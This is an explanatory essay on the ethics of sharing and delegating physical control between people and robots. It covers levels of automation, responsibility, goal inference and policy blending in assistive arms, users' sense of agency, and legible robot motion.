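# Sharing and Delegating the Control of Action Between People and Robots: The Ethical Questions

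## What it means to share or delegate the control of an action

Robots can take over part of the control that a person used to have over a physical action. A surgeon turns a handle and an instrument inside the patient turns with it, while software removes the surgeon's hand tremor. A driver sets a destination and the car steers. Controlling an action involves setting a goal, planning a movement, carrying it out, and monitoring it to correct or stop it if necessary. In both examples, the person and the machine divide these tasks. This division raises ethical questions because people's habits of trusting and blaming one another developed around actions that one person controlled alone or partly delegated to another person.

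Engineers were working on control shared between people and machines decades before roboethics became an organised subject this century. In the 1940s Raymond Goertz, at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, developed linked pairs of mechanical arms that let workers handle dangerous material at a distance, and by the 1970s engineers were placing a computer between the worker and the distant arm. The first roboethics congress was held in San Remo in 2004, according to a chronology in *Outreach initiative*, from IRI, a robotics institute in Barcelona. The European Union then funded ETHICBOTS (2005–2008), which was the first European Commission project on the ethics of robotics, according to the biography of its coordinator, Guglielmo Tamburrini, at ISODARCO, an Italian school on disarmament. The project's entry in CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists three kinds of integration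 for study: people with software agents, with robots that move about in human surroundings, and with devices inside their bodies.

ETHICBOTS worked largely from cases, which Weber, Capurro and colleagues (2008) collected in *Techno-Ethical Case-Studies in Robotics, Bionics, and Related AI Agent Technologies*. Tamburrini kept to that method in later work with the lawyer Daniele Amoroso. In *I sistemi robotici ad autonomia crescente tra etica e diritto* (2019), they use weapons to ask whether a robot should have a given kind of autonomy at all, self-driving cars to ask what rules should govern its behaviour, and surgical robots to ask who stays responsible. They describe two arguments that can occasionally conflict. The first is that if a machine causes fewer accidents than a person, we have a reason, and perhaps a duty, to hand over more control. The second is that people have a right to have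 a human being, not a machine, make certain decisions about them.

### Fetching a cup

Suppose a person with weak arms is sitting at a table with a robot arm bolted to its edge, and wants the cup of tea on the far side. The goal is to have that cup here and now. The plan is how to get it, including whether to grip the cup by the handle or the rim, and whether to move it over the laptop or past it. Execution is the movement itself, in which the joints turn and the fingers close. Monitoring happens at the same time, because someone or something has to notice if the cup is slipping or a child has reached across the table, and slow the arm down or stop it. A person with strong arms does all of this in a couple of seconds without noticing the separate parts.

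In teleoperation, a person directs a robot arm's movements from a distance. In shared control, the person and the robot shape the same movement at the same time. For example, the person pushes a joystick towards a cup while software keeps the gripper level. In delegation, the person leaves part of the action for the robot to decide and carry out, and either keeps or gives up the power to intervene. A person who says "Bring me the tea" is delegating. If they then watch with a finger near the stop button, they are also supervising. If the arm brings tea at seven every morning to a user who is still asleep, it acts without anyone directing or supervising it.

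| Arrangement | Goal | Plan | Movement | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Person | Person | Robot reproduces the person's movement | Person |
| Shared control | Person, though the robot may have to guess it | Both | Both at once | Both |
| Delegation under supervision | Person | Robot | Robot | Robot, and a person who can step in |
| Nobody in the loop | Person, in advance, often as a general rule | Robot | Robot | Robot |

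A person is "in the loop" if the robot needs their approval for each action, "on the loop" if they can veto an action before or while the robot performs it, and "out of the loop" if they have no part in the action once the robot has started. These terms suit delegation better than shared control, where the person contributes continuously and there is no separate moment of approval.

Shared control has a simple mathematical form. Selvaggio, Cognetti and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomy in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, write the command that reaches the robot as

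u = α·u_h + (1 − α)·u_a

where u_h is the human's input, u_a is the input of the autonomous controller, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. Say the person pushes the arm towards the cup at 10 centimetres per second, while the controller, having detected a vase in the way, commands 5 centimetres per second backwards. With α at 0.6 the arm moves forward at 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 centimetres per second. Neither party commanded that speed.

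Either a person or the system must also set the weight α. Selvaggio and colleagues reserve "shared control" for systems in which a human sets the weight, and use "shared autonomy" for systems that adjust it themselves, for instance by estimating what the user is trying to do. Many engineers use the two terms interchangeably, but the difference is ethically important because setting the weight is itself a form of control. In a shared-autonomy system, software sets how much the user's input affects the action from moment to moment.

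Sharing control also differs from trading it. People share control when they and the robot work on the same movement together. They trade it when they give the robot a whole part of the task and take it back later. Trading involves a handover, and the person may not be ready for it.

### What perception, planning and learning add

Amoroso and Tamburrini call a machine autonomous with respect to a task if it can perform that task without human intervention after activation. Their example is a thermostat that switches a boiler on and off, which raises no ethical concern. This operational autonomy differs from the personal autonomy of moral philosophy, which presupposes awareness of oneself and the world and the freedom to act on one's own intentions. They argue that no realistically foreseeable device would have personal autonomy. On their account, the new problems come from machines whose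 tasks require complex perception, cognition and judgement, which until recently only people could supply.

When a user delegates perception, the robot acts on its own picture of the scene, which the user cannot see. For example, the user may see two cups and want the one with tea in it, while the arm's camera has detected only the other cup or placed the teacup's rim two centimetres too far to the left. The arm can then knock the tea over even though the instruction was fine and the movement was accurate.

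When a robot plans an action, it chooses means that its user did not specify. Someone who asks for tea has usually not thought about the route it will take. The shortest route may pass over a laptop or a sleeping baby, and the user would have ruled it out if asked. The planner follows only the limits that its engineers wrote in and any that the user remembered to add.

A robot with a learned policy, meaning a rule from sensor readings to movements that it acquired from data, can behave in ways that no one wrote down. For example, it might grip cups by the rim because most of the cups in its training data had no handles. Engineers couldn't find this tendency by reading the code, because no line of code contains it. They can test for it, but only if they think to try cups with handles.

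### One number for the whole action

The best-known ranking of such arrangements comes from two engineers at MIT. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators, and set out ten levels of automation. In paraphrase:

1. The human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
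2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the human need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the human may or may not do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the human in plenty of time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the human what it did.
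8. The computer does the whole job and tells the human only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and tells the human only if it decides that the human should know.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, does it, and decides whether to tell the human.

The human is in the loop up to level 5, on the loop at level 6, and out of the loop from level 7. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the robot tells the human afterwards. This does not affect the current cup of tea, but it matters a good deal for the next one, because a user who never hears about near misses has no reason to switch the arm off.

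A single number for the whole action doesn't show which parts of it the user has delegated. Two robot arms can both be at level 5 even though one user has handed over the goal and the other only a detail of the route. The first arm proposes that its user drink something now, chooses the cup, and waits for a yes. The second is told to fetch that particular cup and asks only whether it may pass to the left of the vase. One arm can also be at several levels at once, with the goal at level 1, the route at level 6, and the force of the grip at level 8 because users don't want reports on it.

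Sheridan himself helped to revise the scheme in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which separates four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting) and lets each have its own level of automation. This is an improvement because it brings out the case of a user who makes every decision but bases it on information that the machine has selected. The paper also points out that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) had already described one such change, the spread of jobs whose holders have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

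Selvaggio and colleagues would replace discrete levels with a spectrum, because a shared-autonomy robot may change its share of control continuously during a single movement. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with a critic that models based on levels may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems. Sheridan and Verplank never meant their scale as a guide to design. It works as a rough vocabulary, but a system's rank on it does not show whether a person has kept or lost the part of the action that mattered to them.

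### Control, knowledge and four senses of "responsible"

Philosophers since Aristotle have usually set two conditions for holding someone morally responsible for an action. The person must have had enough control over it, and must have known, or been in a position to know, what they were doing and its probable consequences. Force and honest ignorance are therefore the standard excuses, but neither always removes responsibility. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel has no control at the moment of the crash, but can still be responsible for it because they chose to set off tired.

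Delegating to a robot makes both conditions harder to meet. A user who leaves the plan to the arm has less control over the means, and one who relies on its camera knows less about what the arm is reacting to. With a learned policy, the engineers know less as well. The user still decides whether to delegate, so responsibility for a spill is often traced back to an earlier decision, such as switching on the arm that morning when it had already dropped two cups. How far back it can reasonably be traced depends on what the user could have known about the arm. Nagenborg, Capurro and colleagues (2008), in *Ethical Regulations on Robotics in Europe*, a paper from the ETHICBOTS project, accordingly call for robots to give people enough information to foresee what the robots will do.

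The word "responsible" also covers several relations, some of which can hold without the others. Suppose the arm spills the tea over a visitor's hand. The arm caused the harm, and so, less directly, did the user's command and the maker's software. A loose bolt can cause harm in this sense too. People are blameworthy if they did wrong while meeting the conditions of control and knowledge, and possibly no one here did. People are answerable if they owe an explanation. The user may well owe the visitor one ("I have used it every day for a year and it has never done that") without being at fault. Legal liability determines who must pay or accept punishment, and it does not always require blame. Since 1985, for example, European law has made producers liable for damage from defective products without proof of negligence.

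Deciding not to delegate can also be a fault. Nagenborg and colleagues mention American court decisions from 1975 and 1981 under which a pilot who fails to use the autopilot in a crisis may count as negligent. Anyone who recommends keeping all control in human hands therefore has to compare how well the person and the machine would do the job.

### Between a tool and an assistant

A person who fetches the cup with a pair of tongs is using a tool that does no planning of its own. If the cup falls, the fault lies with the user or with whoever made the tongs. A person who asks a human assistant to fetch it has fully delegated the action. The assistant works out the route, as the robot does, but she also understands what the request is for. She will bring the tea and leave the cup of paintbrush water beside it, even though nobody mentioned the water. She can object that the tea is still too hot.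 If she carries it over the baby anyway, she can be held responsible, though the person who told her to hurry may also be to blame.

A robot arm can work out the details of a plan as a human assistant would, but it can no more take the blame for the result than a pair of tongs can. A manufacturer can make the robot more like an assistant by adding a temperature sensor and a spoken warning, and a robot that runs on a language model can question or refuse an order in fluent sentences. These features help the user catch mistakes, but they do not make the robot capable of owing an apology to anyone harmed. Part of the blame for a bad outcome may pass to a human assistant, but if a robot does the task, that part must fall on some other person or on no one. Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, discusses the related questions of whether people and robots can act jointly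 and whether robots can occupy institutional roles. A role such as porter or nurse involves both tasks and duties, and it is much easier to see how a robot could take on the tasks than the duties.

Nagenborg and colleagues define autonomous machines by the principle of delegation. They deny that a machine's complexity releases its developers, since the profession's codes of ethics commit engineers to accepting responsibility. They propose that when a robot that learns does damage, its keeper should have to prove that they were not at fault, for example by showing that they followed the operating instructions. If the keeper can prove this, the producer would be responsible. A recorder like an aircraft's black box could help experts establish what happened. German law already holds dog keepers responsible for road accidents caused by a failure to supervise the animal. Nagenborg and colleagues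 find it plausible to treat robot keepers the same way, though they note that earlier German work had questioned the model.

The comparison fits in that a dog, too, acts unpredictably and cannot bear blame, but a dog has no manufacturer who chose its training data and can change its behaviour overnight with an update. The rule about proof is a sensible liability rule because it gives the visitor with the scalded hand someone to claim from, but it does not change who is to blame. If the keeper followed every instruction and the producer ran every reasonable test, the result is a responsibility gap, a harm for which somebody should be answerable although nobody meets the conditions. One response is to prevent such cases by designing for what philosophers call meaningful human control. This requires that the system respond to relevant human reasons and that its conduct be traceable to a person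 who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it.

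## An assistive robot arm that guesses what its user wants

An assistive arm can respond to its user's reasons only if it can work out what the user is trying to do, and most users have few ways of telling it. A robot hand can move along three axes and turn about each of them, but a joystick for someone with limited hand movement may have only two axes. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017), people steered an arm with a two-axis joystick by switching between three modes, each covering some of the hand's movements. Users could instead name their goal aloud, but goals often lie on a continuum (how big a bite to cut, exactly where to put the cup down), and earlier work reviewed in the paper suggests that having to state them makes the collaboration less effective. Many assistive arms therefore infer the goal from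 how the user begins to move.

They do this in a loop. A camera finds the objects the user might want, and the software treats these as possible goals. The user gives a command with a joystick or through a brain-computer interface, which decodes electrical signals from the brain into a direction and a speed. The software estimates the probability of each goal by comparing the command with the movement that goal would require. It then computes a movement towards the likely goal, combines it with the user's command, and sends the result to the motors. Javdani and colleagues ran their loop 50 times a second so the arm would feel responsive.

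### From a push on the joystick to a probability

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, set out a version of the inference that later systems have built on. It assumes that people move fairly efficiently towards what they want. Engineers give every movement a cost, for example its length, and assume that a user becomes exponentially less likely to make a movement as its cost grows. A goal is then more probable the less the movement so far has cost as a way of reaching it:

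P(goal | movement so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−extra cost)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability that the software gave the goal before the user moved. The extra cost is the cost of the movement so far, plus the cheapest way of finishing from here, minus the cheapest way of going from the start to that goal. It is zero for a user who has kept to the ideal route and grows with every detour. The software scales the results so that they add up to 1. (In this simple form the rule needs a quadratic cost, such as the sum of squared speeds. Other costs bring in a correction term.)

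Suppose a user has two cups in front of her, and the arm starts by assigning them equal probability. By the arm's cost function, her first push is 0.2 worse than the ideal route to the left cup and 1.2 worse than the ideal route to the right one. Since exp(−0.2) is 0.82 and exp(−1.2) is 0.30, the left cup now gets a probability of 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.30) = 0.73, and the right cup gets 0.27.

Those probabilities depend on the prior as well as the push. If the engineers had set the prior so that this user was three times as likely to want the right cup as the left, the same push would give the left cup a probability of 0.48, and the arm would favor the right cup instead.

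A cruder arm could assume that the user wants the nearest object. Dragan and Srinivasa compared the two approaches on recorded movements of people reaching for the farther of two objects. The rule that took account of the starting point picked the right object for much more of the movement. Dragan and Srinivasa point out that this set-up put the nearest-object rule at a disadvantage, but that rule still did worse after they allowed for this.

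### Combining two commands

Once the arm has a guess, it has to decide how much to act on it. Dragan and Srinivasa call this policy blending. It is the weighted sum that Selvaggio and colleagues use, except that the weight, a, is now the robot's share instead of the person's:

u = (1 − a)·u_human + a·u_robot

When a = 0, the user teleoperates the arm, and when a = 1, her input has no effect. Many older methods are special cases of this one. For example, an arm that takes over near an object switches a from 0 to 1 when the hand comes close.

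Suppose the robot guesses wrong. The user wants the cup on the right, but the robot is heading for the one on the left at 10 centimetres per second, and the engineers have fixed a at 0.7. If she pushes back at the same speed, the arm moves at 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 10 = 4 centimetres per second, still towards the left cup. In general, if both push at speed v in opposite directions, the arm moves at (2a − 1)·v in the robot's direction. So if a is above one half, pushing back at equal speed slows the arm but cannot reverse it. To reverse it here, she would have to push at more than 23 centimetres per second, which the joystick may not allow.

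Dragan and Srinivasa prove that a blended arm can't get stuck where no input from the user would move it, except in contrived cases such as a robot that exactly cancels whatever the user does. This guarantee doesn't rule out the failure in the example, where the arm moves steadily towards the wrong cup.

Control can return to the user if the weight a depends on the robot's confidence, which can be measured as the probability of the likelier cup minus the probability of the other. Suppose the robot has become more confident about the left cup, with extra costs of 0.2 for the left and 2.2 for the right. The left cup's probability is now 0.88 and a is 0.76, so when the user first pushes back, the arm keeps moving towards the left cup at about 5 centimetres per second. But her pushing is a detour from the left cup, so that cup's extra cost rises. When it reaches 1.2, the probability has dropped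 to 0.73 and a to 0.46, and the arm starts to back away. When it reaches 2.2, the cups are equally likely, a is zero, and the arm moves exactly as she pushes.

This works only if the software doesn't treat the arm's own movement as evidence of what the user wants. During those first moments, the arm was still moving left while the user pushed right. If the software had counted that movement as evidence, it would have assigned the left cup a higher probability and pulled harder toward it. Javdani and colleagues identify this feedback and prevent it by computing the probabilities from the user's inputs alone.

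Dragan and Srinivasa saw users regain control in this way. When the robot moved aggressively toward the wrong object, people quickly moved against it, its confidence in its guess fell, and it began to follow them. They also found that users moved less precisely when the robot helped a lot, which made it harder to infer the goals that its help depended on.

Engineers are still working out how to weight the person's commands against the robot's. *BlenDAgger* (2026) applies blending when a person corrects a robot that is running a learned policy. It gives the person more control when their command diverges from the robot's, when the policy is uncertain, or when they push hard. A user fighting for the right cup would gain control because their command diverges from the robot's, and probably also because they are pushing hard. *SAPS* (2026) compares three rules for combining a person's commands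 with those of a large pretrained policy: one party takes over, the two split control evenly, or the weight depends on how closely the two commands agree. Under the even split, a user who pushed back at the same speed as the robot's command would bring the arm to a halt.

### Helping before the goal is certain

An arm that waits until it is confident of what its user wants may not help much. In the feeding experiment by Javdani and colleagues, people used a robot-held fork to pick up one of several bites on a plate. A predict-then-help arm assisted only 31 per cent of the time on average, and it took 29.4 seconds to reach its confidence threshold.

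Their own method considers all the possible goals at once instead of settling on one. For each movement the arm could make, the software calculates how much work would remain for each bite the user might want. It weights these amounts by how likely each goal is, adds them up, and picks the movement with the lowest total. If both cups stand on the far side of the table, moving forward helps with either, so the arm can start immediately even when they are equally likely. If the hand is midway between them, no movement helps with both, and the arm has to wait for the user to steer toward one. When picking up food, the robot turned the fork to the right angle and brought it close to all the bites. Users said this early help was the most useful because that part of the job was the slowest.

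The method also avoids a danger of averaging the user's movement with the robot's. If the user steers left round a vase while the robot steers right, either path would miss the vase, but their average would hit it. Javdani and colleagues have the robot choose its movement after seeing the user's, taking the combined result into account.

People reached their goals faster and with less joystick input than with blending. They preferred the new method for feeding but had no significant preference between the methods for simple grasping. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) reports an earlier test of the approach, which also received mixed ratings. Users in that test cited a trade-off between keeping control and finishing quickly.

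The arm postpones the choice between cups for as long as it can, so its early help commits the user to less. But in the grasping version, the arm moves toward the position with the lowest expected cost even when the user gives no input, so it may creep forward while the user pauses to think. Letting the arm move only while the user pushes the joystick makes it somewhat slower, but lets the user start the action and stop it by letting go.

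### What users feel and what they choose

Dragan and Srinivasa tested eight students, who steered a robot arm with their own body movements to grasp one of two objects. In a "timid" mode, the robot's share of control rose with its confidence but never reached full control. In an "aggressive" mode, the robot took full control as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. A task took about 28 seconds on average, and a wrong guess added 30 seconds. The aggressive mode was faster when the task was hard and the guess right, but much slower when the guess was wrong. They estimate that the aggressive mode saves time overall only if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16 per cent of cases, though this figure is rough because there were only eight participants.

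On easy tasks, when the robot guessed correctly, some of these students chose the timid mode although it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the robot's movement in the aggressive mode without realising that they no longer controlled it. They still had a sense of agency, the experience of causing the movement. In a later paper, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) conclude that the weight should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and even on the particular user.

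Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, measured that experience directly. Twenty-four people used a joystick to bring a robot arm up to a small can, with the robot's share of control set at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They weren't told which setting they had. Afterwards they rated statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm" on a five-point scale. As the robot's share rose, these ratings fell and the arm's path got shorter, so people tended to feel more in control when they performed worse (the correlation between path length and sense of agency was 0.52). The robot already knew which object was the goal, so wrong guesses can't explain the loss of agency.

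The trade-off isn't strict, since some runs with a high robot share were close to the shortest path and still scored above neutral. In a second part, participants set the share themselves with a dial. The average setting was at or near one half in 54 per cent of 192 trials, around full automation in 20 per cent, and zero in 5 per cent. But the dial started at one half, and in two thirds of trials nobody touched it during the movement, so the 54 per cent may reflect the starting position more than what people want. Collier and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to disabled users, who may experience agency differently. They cite an earlier three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries, in which full automation took much less effort but participants were, on average, more satisfied with manual control by the end.

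In a third experiment, the machine pushed on the hand itself. In *Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction*, Endo, Fröhner and colleagues (2020) had 22 healthy adults move a handle to one of three targets while a motor nudged it the right way, the wrong way, or not at all. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated their agency at 0.68 with the right nudge, 0.56 with the wrong one, and 0.76 with none. The paper stresses that people felt more agency with correct help than with wrong help, although they contributed less of the movement, but this difference was only a trend. Only the difference between a wrong nudge and no nudge was clear. Taken with the 2025 study, this suggests that good help reduces the sense of agency somewhat and bad help probably reduces it more.

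Each of the three experiments lasted about one session, and people may change their minds about help as they get used to it. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026) followed six blind participants through three weekly sessions in a museum with a suitcase-shaped guide robot. The robot steered throughout. When people or objects blocked the way, participants could ask bystanders to move or help, or press a button to have the robot ask. The table gives the percentage of these interactions that each participant (P1 to P6) left to the robot, rounded to whole numbers.

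| Session | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 0 | 83 | 86 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Second week | 57 | 88 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Third week | 13 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 55 |

Delegation mostly grew, for reasons that differed from person to person. P4 finds it hard to approach strangers and was glad to have the robot do it. P1 has wanted since childhood to do the same things as sighted people, and saw no need for a robot to say what he could say himself. He used the button in the second week because the museum was noisy and his voice wasn't carrying, then largely went back to speaking. Part of what looks like growing trust may therefore be a response to crowds, which varied from week to week. Six people are too few to show how common either pattern is, but P1's figures show that a robot that learned his preference in week two would have got it wrong in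 week three.

### When the machine moves the body or reads the brain

Someone who dislikes what a table-mounted arm is doing can let go of the joystick, but a wearable robot, such as a powered frame that moves the legs, moves the user's body with it. Kapeller, Felzmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Taxonomy of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications of Wearable Robots*, quote the question "Am I walking in the suit, or is the suit walking me?" Drawing on three workshops with engineers, clinicians, lawyers and philosophers, they list ways in which the device's movement can differ from what the user wants. The device may have no program for the movement, or may produce it in a way the user doesn't want. Training reduces these mismatches, partly because users learn to intend the movements that the machine can make, which means the suit's designers influence how they walk.

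Other devices move the user's body by making the muscles contract with small electric currents. In *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies*, the product of a week-long seminar of 24 experts, Mueller, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues (2026) place such technologies on a range, from those that prompt a movement but leave the decision to the person to those that generate the movement so strongly that the person can hardly resist. In the two-cup example, the user regained control by pushing back, but someone whose arm muscles the machine is contracting cannot do that.

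It is also hard for users of brain-computer interfaces, for a different reason. Signals recorded through the scalp are noisy, so the decoder's output may show only roughly where the user wants to go. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Johannes Lee and colleagues added AI "copilots" that helped such users reach their goals. With a copilot, a participant with paralysis hit targets on a screen at 3.9 times his unaided rate. He could also use a robot arm to move a series of blocks to set positions, which he could not do without the copilot. These are large gains for one person, on tasks whose goals the experimenters had chosen. The results measure task success, not how far the movements felt like his own.

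### Does the help enlarge the user's autonomy or replace it?

Personal autonomy, as distinct from a robot's autonomy, is roughly a person's ability to live by their own reasons and choices. On one view, assistive arms increase it. A person who can't reach a cup has no real choice about whether to drink tea, and an arm that brings her the cup restores that choice. The usual alternative is a human carer, who also guesses what she wants and has other people to look after. On this view, she is more autonomous the more of her goals she achieves, so an engineer who improves the arm's success rate also improves her autonomy.

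The opposing view is that the arm can replace her choice with its guess. A ramp or a pair of glasses also helps people do what they want, but neither works by predicting what that is. Dragan and Srinivasa write that in assistive teleoperation "the robot executes what the user actually wants rather than what the user commands". The software decides what she actually wants. Even if it is right and she gets her tea, on this view she has had less say than a person whose commands the arm simply carried out.

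The experiments on sense of agency can't show which of the two views is right, because a person can feel in control without being in control, and vice versa. The students who followed the robot without noticing felt like authors of a movement they weren't controlling. A person who sends someone out for milk has no sense of agency over the walk to the shop, but nobody thinks her less autonomous for it. The two views differ over what to include among a person's ends. If the user's only end is the tea, help that delivers it can hardly threaten her autonomy. If she also cares how she gets it, or about doing it herself, she can end up worse off by her own standards even if the arm always succeeds.

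On the first view, a wrong guess is an ordinary failure, to be reduced with better cameras and better inference. This seems right when the user notices the error and corrects it, since she loses a few seconds and gets the cup she wanted. (An emergency stop that overrides her to protect a child's hand is a separate matter, because it doesn't rest on a guess about what she wants.) The case is harder when she notices the error and gives in. She wanted the right cup, but the arm is nearly at the left one and correcting it is tiring, so she drinks from the left. The arm records a quick success with little joystick input. The experimenters in these studies could tell right guesses from wrong ones because they had assigned the goals. At home nobody assigns them, and Javdani and colleagues assume in their model that users don't change their goals in response to the help. A success rate that includes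 cases where the user gave up her choice can't measure autonomy, so here the second view is right about the evidence, even where the first is right about the aim.

How easily a user can read the arm's movement also matters here, because she can't contest a mistake she hasn't noticed. One comment from the students was that help is good "if you can tell that [the robot] is doing the right thing".

Some users prefer a slower route. Suppose a user wants the left cup, but she has spilled tea on a laptop before, so she takes a wide route that happens to pass near the right cup. The inference rule treats a detour as evidence against a goal. Her detour can swap the extra costs, to 1.2 for the left cup and 0.2 for the right, which lowers the left cup's probability from 0.73 to 0.27. The robot has mistaken a preference about the route for a preference about the cup. Even if it identifies the cup correctly,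 it will pull her towards the short path. Dragan and Srinivasa found a version of this problem in their data. Some people moved one joint at a time, which is a sensible way to divide up the task, but a rule based on path length doesn't account for it.

Some systems go further and deliberately steer the user. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that guides people towards a more effective strategy, sometimes against their preference, while trying to keep their trust. This helps a user who wants the fastest method and hasn't spotted it. But if she is moving slowly because she is practising after a stroke, the guidance interferes with her practice, and her trust in the robot makes her less likely to object. The robot can't tell from a user's movements which of these situations she is in.

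A defender of the first view can reply that taking the slow route is one of her goals and belongs in the cost function. That is correct, but it concedes the main point, because someone then has to find out the costs from her. A dial like the one in the 2025 study lets her choose how much help she gets but not which route the arm takes, and in most trials the setting didn't change during the movement. It would probably be better to let her set the amount of help and a few limits before the task starts, and to ask again after some weeks. P1's changes of mind in the museum are a reason not to treat the first answer as final.

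In the last case, a user with paralysis thinks of moving the arm towards a cup, the decoder produces a wavering signal, and the machine completes the reach and the grasp. The first view is strongest here. Without the machine there would have been no movement, and requiring him to steer every centimetre would protect his control over an action he could not perform. If he wanted that cup, fetching it was his action in the sense that matters most to him. He set the goal and the machine worked out the details, much as a human assistant would.

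The same case also shows why the second view can't be dismissed. The weaker the signal, the more the machine relies on its own guess, and the less able the user is to contradict it. If he changes his mind halfway, the same noisy decoder has to detect his new intention, and it may correct the change as an error. A completed grasp is then poor evidence that he still wanted the cup when the fingers closed. Designers could reduce this problem without giving up the help by making the arm pause before the grasp until the user confirms. They could also add a stop signal that doesn't depend on the decoder, such as a sound or a deliberate blink if the user can manage one. The pause would make the arm slower on any test of task success, but users should be able to choose when to have it, for example by turning it off for a cup of water and keeping it for hot tea.

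## Experiments on whether people can read a robot's intention from its movement

People guess a robot's goal from its movement, much as an assistive arm estimates its user's goal from the way she starts to move. A visitor who sees the arm move across the table may want to know whether it is reaching for the cup or for the glass beside her hand, and often she can judge only from the movement. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two properties of such movements. A movement is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. It is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. In terms of probability, legibility depends on P(goal | movement) and predictability on P(movement | goal).

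The movement people expect from a robot when they know its goal can differ from the movement that best reveals the goal. For example, a robot might be fetching the right-hand one of two bottles that stand close together on the far side of a table. Someone who knows this expects the hand to go straight there, because people generally expect others to act efficiently. But the straight paths to the two bottles are almost the same for the first half of the way, so someone who doesn't know the goal can't yet tell which bottle the robot is reaching for. If the hand swings out to the right first, she can tell almost at once, because that would be a roundabout way to reach the left bottle, but the person who already knew the goal will find the curve odd.

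Dragan and colleagues tested this by showing videos to 432 people recruited online. In each video, a disc on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person went for one of two objects by a direct or a curved path. The person's head was cropped out so that viewers couldn't follow the eyes. Some viewers first imagined and drew the path they expected, then rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

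On average, the direct path matched expectations better by 0.8 points. The curve let people name the goal sooner. It scored 6.75 on a measure combining speed and accuracy, compared with 5.73 for the direct path and about 2.5 expected from random guessing. Both effects were small, and with HERB the direct path was no more predictable than the curve. People agree about the efficient way for a disc to cross a screen, but not about the efficient way for a jointed arm to pick something up. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach, they got five different answers. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would have to come round the side to avoid knocking over the other object, another thought it could move only one joint at a time, and a third expected it to grasp from above.

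### Scoring a path

The legibility score is the average probability that an observer assigns to the true goal during the movement, with early moments weighted more:

legibility = Σ w(t) × P(true goal | movement up to t) / Σ w(t)

The probabilities come from the same goal-inference rule that the assistive arm used, but here the rule models a person watching the robot. Here is an invented example with three moments, weighted 3, 2 and 1.

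| Path | Early (weight 3) | Middle (weight 2) | Late (weight 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Curved | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The direct path scores (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.9) / 6 = 0.60, and the curve scores (3 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.95) / 6 = 0.81. The last moment, when the two paths are almost equally clear, gets the least weight because by then the hand is nearly at the bottle and anyone can see where it is going.

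To plan a legible movement, the software starts with the direct path and gradually bends it in whatever direction raises the score. With two goals and a simple cost function, the score keeps rising however far the path bends. The inference rule compares the goals only with each other, so even an extreme detour can count as strong evidence for one of them. Suppose the hand has swung so wide that its path is 10 units worse than the ideal route to the right bottle and 14 units worse than the ideal route to the left one. The path fits both goals poorly, but the rule gives the right bottle a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−4)), or 0.98. A person watching would more likely conclude that the robot was broken or was reaching for something else.

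Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limit how costly, and so how unexpected, the path may become. Once the path reaches that limit, the software in effect maximises legibility − λ × cost, where the penalty λ is just large enough to keep the path within the limit. Dragan and Srinivasa call the permitted range a trust region because they trust their model of the observer only within it.

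The right limit depends on the people watching, so the researchers looked for it by experiment. They analysed answers from 297 people, each of whom watched a disc follow one of seven paths, from the direct one to one with a cost limit of 320. Legibility rose until the limit reached 40 and then stopped rising. The researchers were surprised that it didn't clearly fall at higher limits, but many people who saw the widest curve had stopped the video near the beginning. So they showed 90 other people the first half of a path and asked where the disc was going. People were more confident when the limit was 40 than when they saw the widest curve, and more of those who saw the widest curve thought the disc was going to neither goal.

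### Making tea with a robot

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had people work beside a robot rather than watch a video. Eighteen participants filled tea orders with HERB. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins. Each person filled four orders with each of three kinds of movement: predictable, legible and what the researchers called functional. The functional movement reached the cup without hitting anything but twisted about on the way. The researchers chose the least legible of several functional paths, so this condition was close to a worst case. The main test was the third order, when the two remaining cups stood close together.

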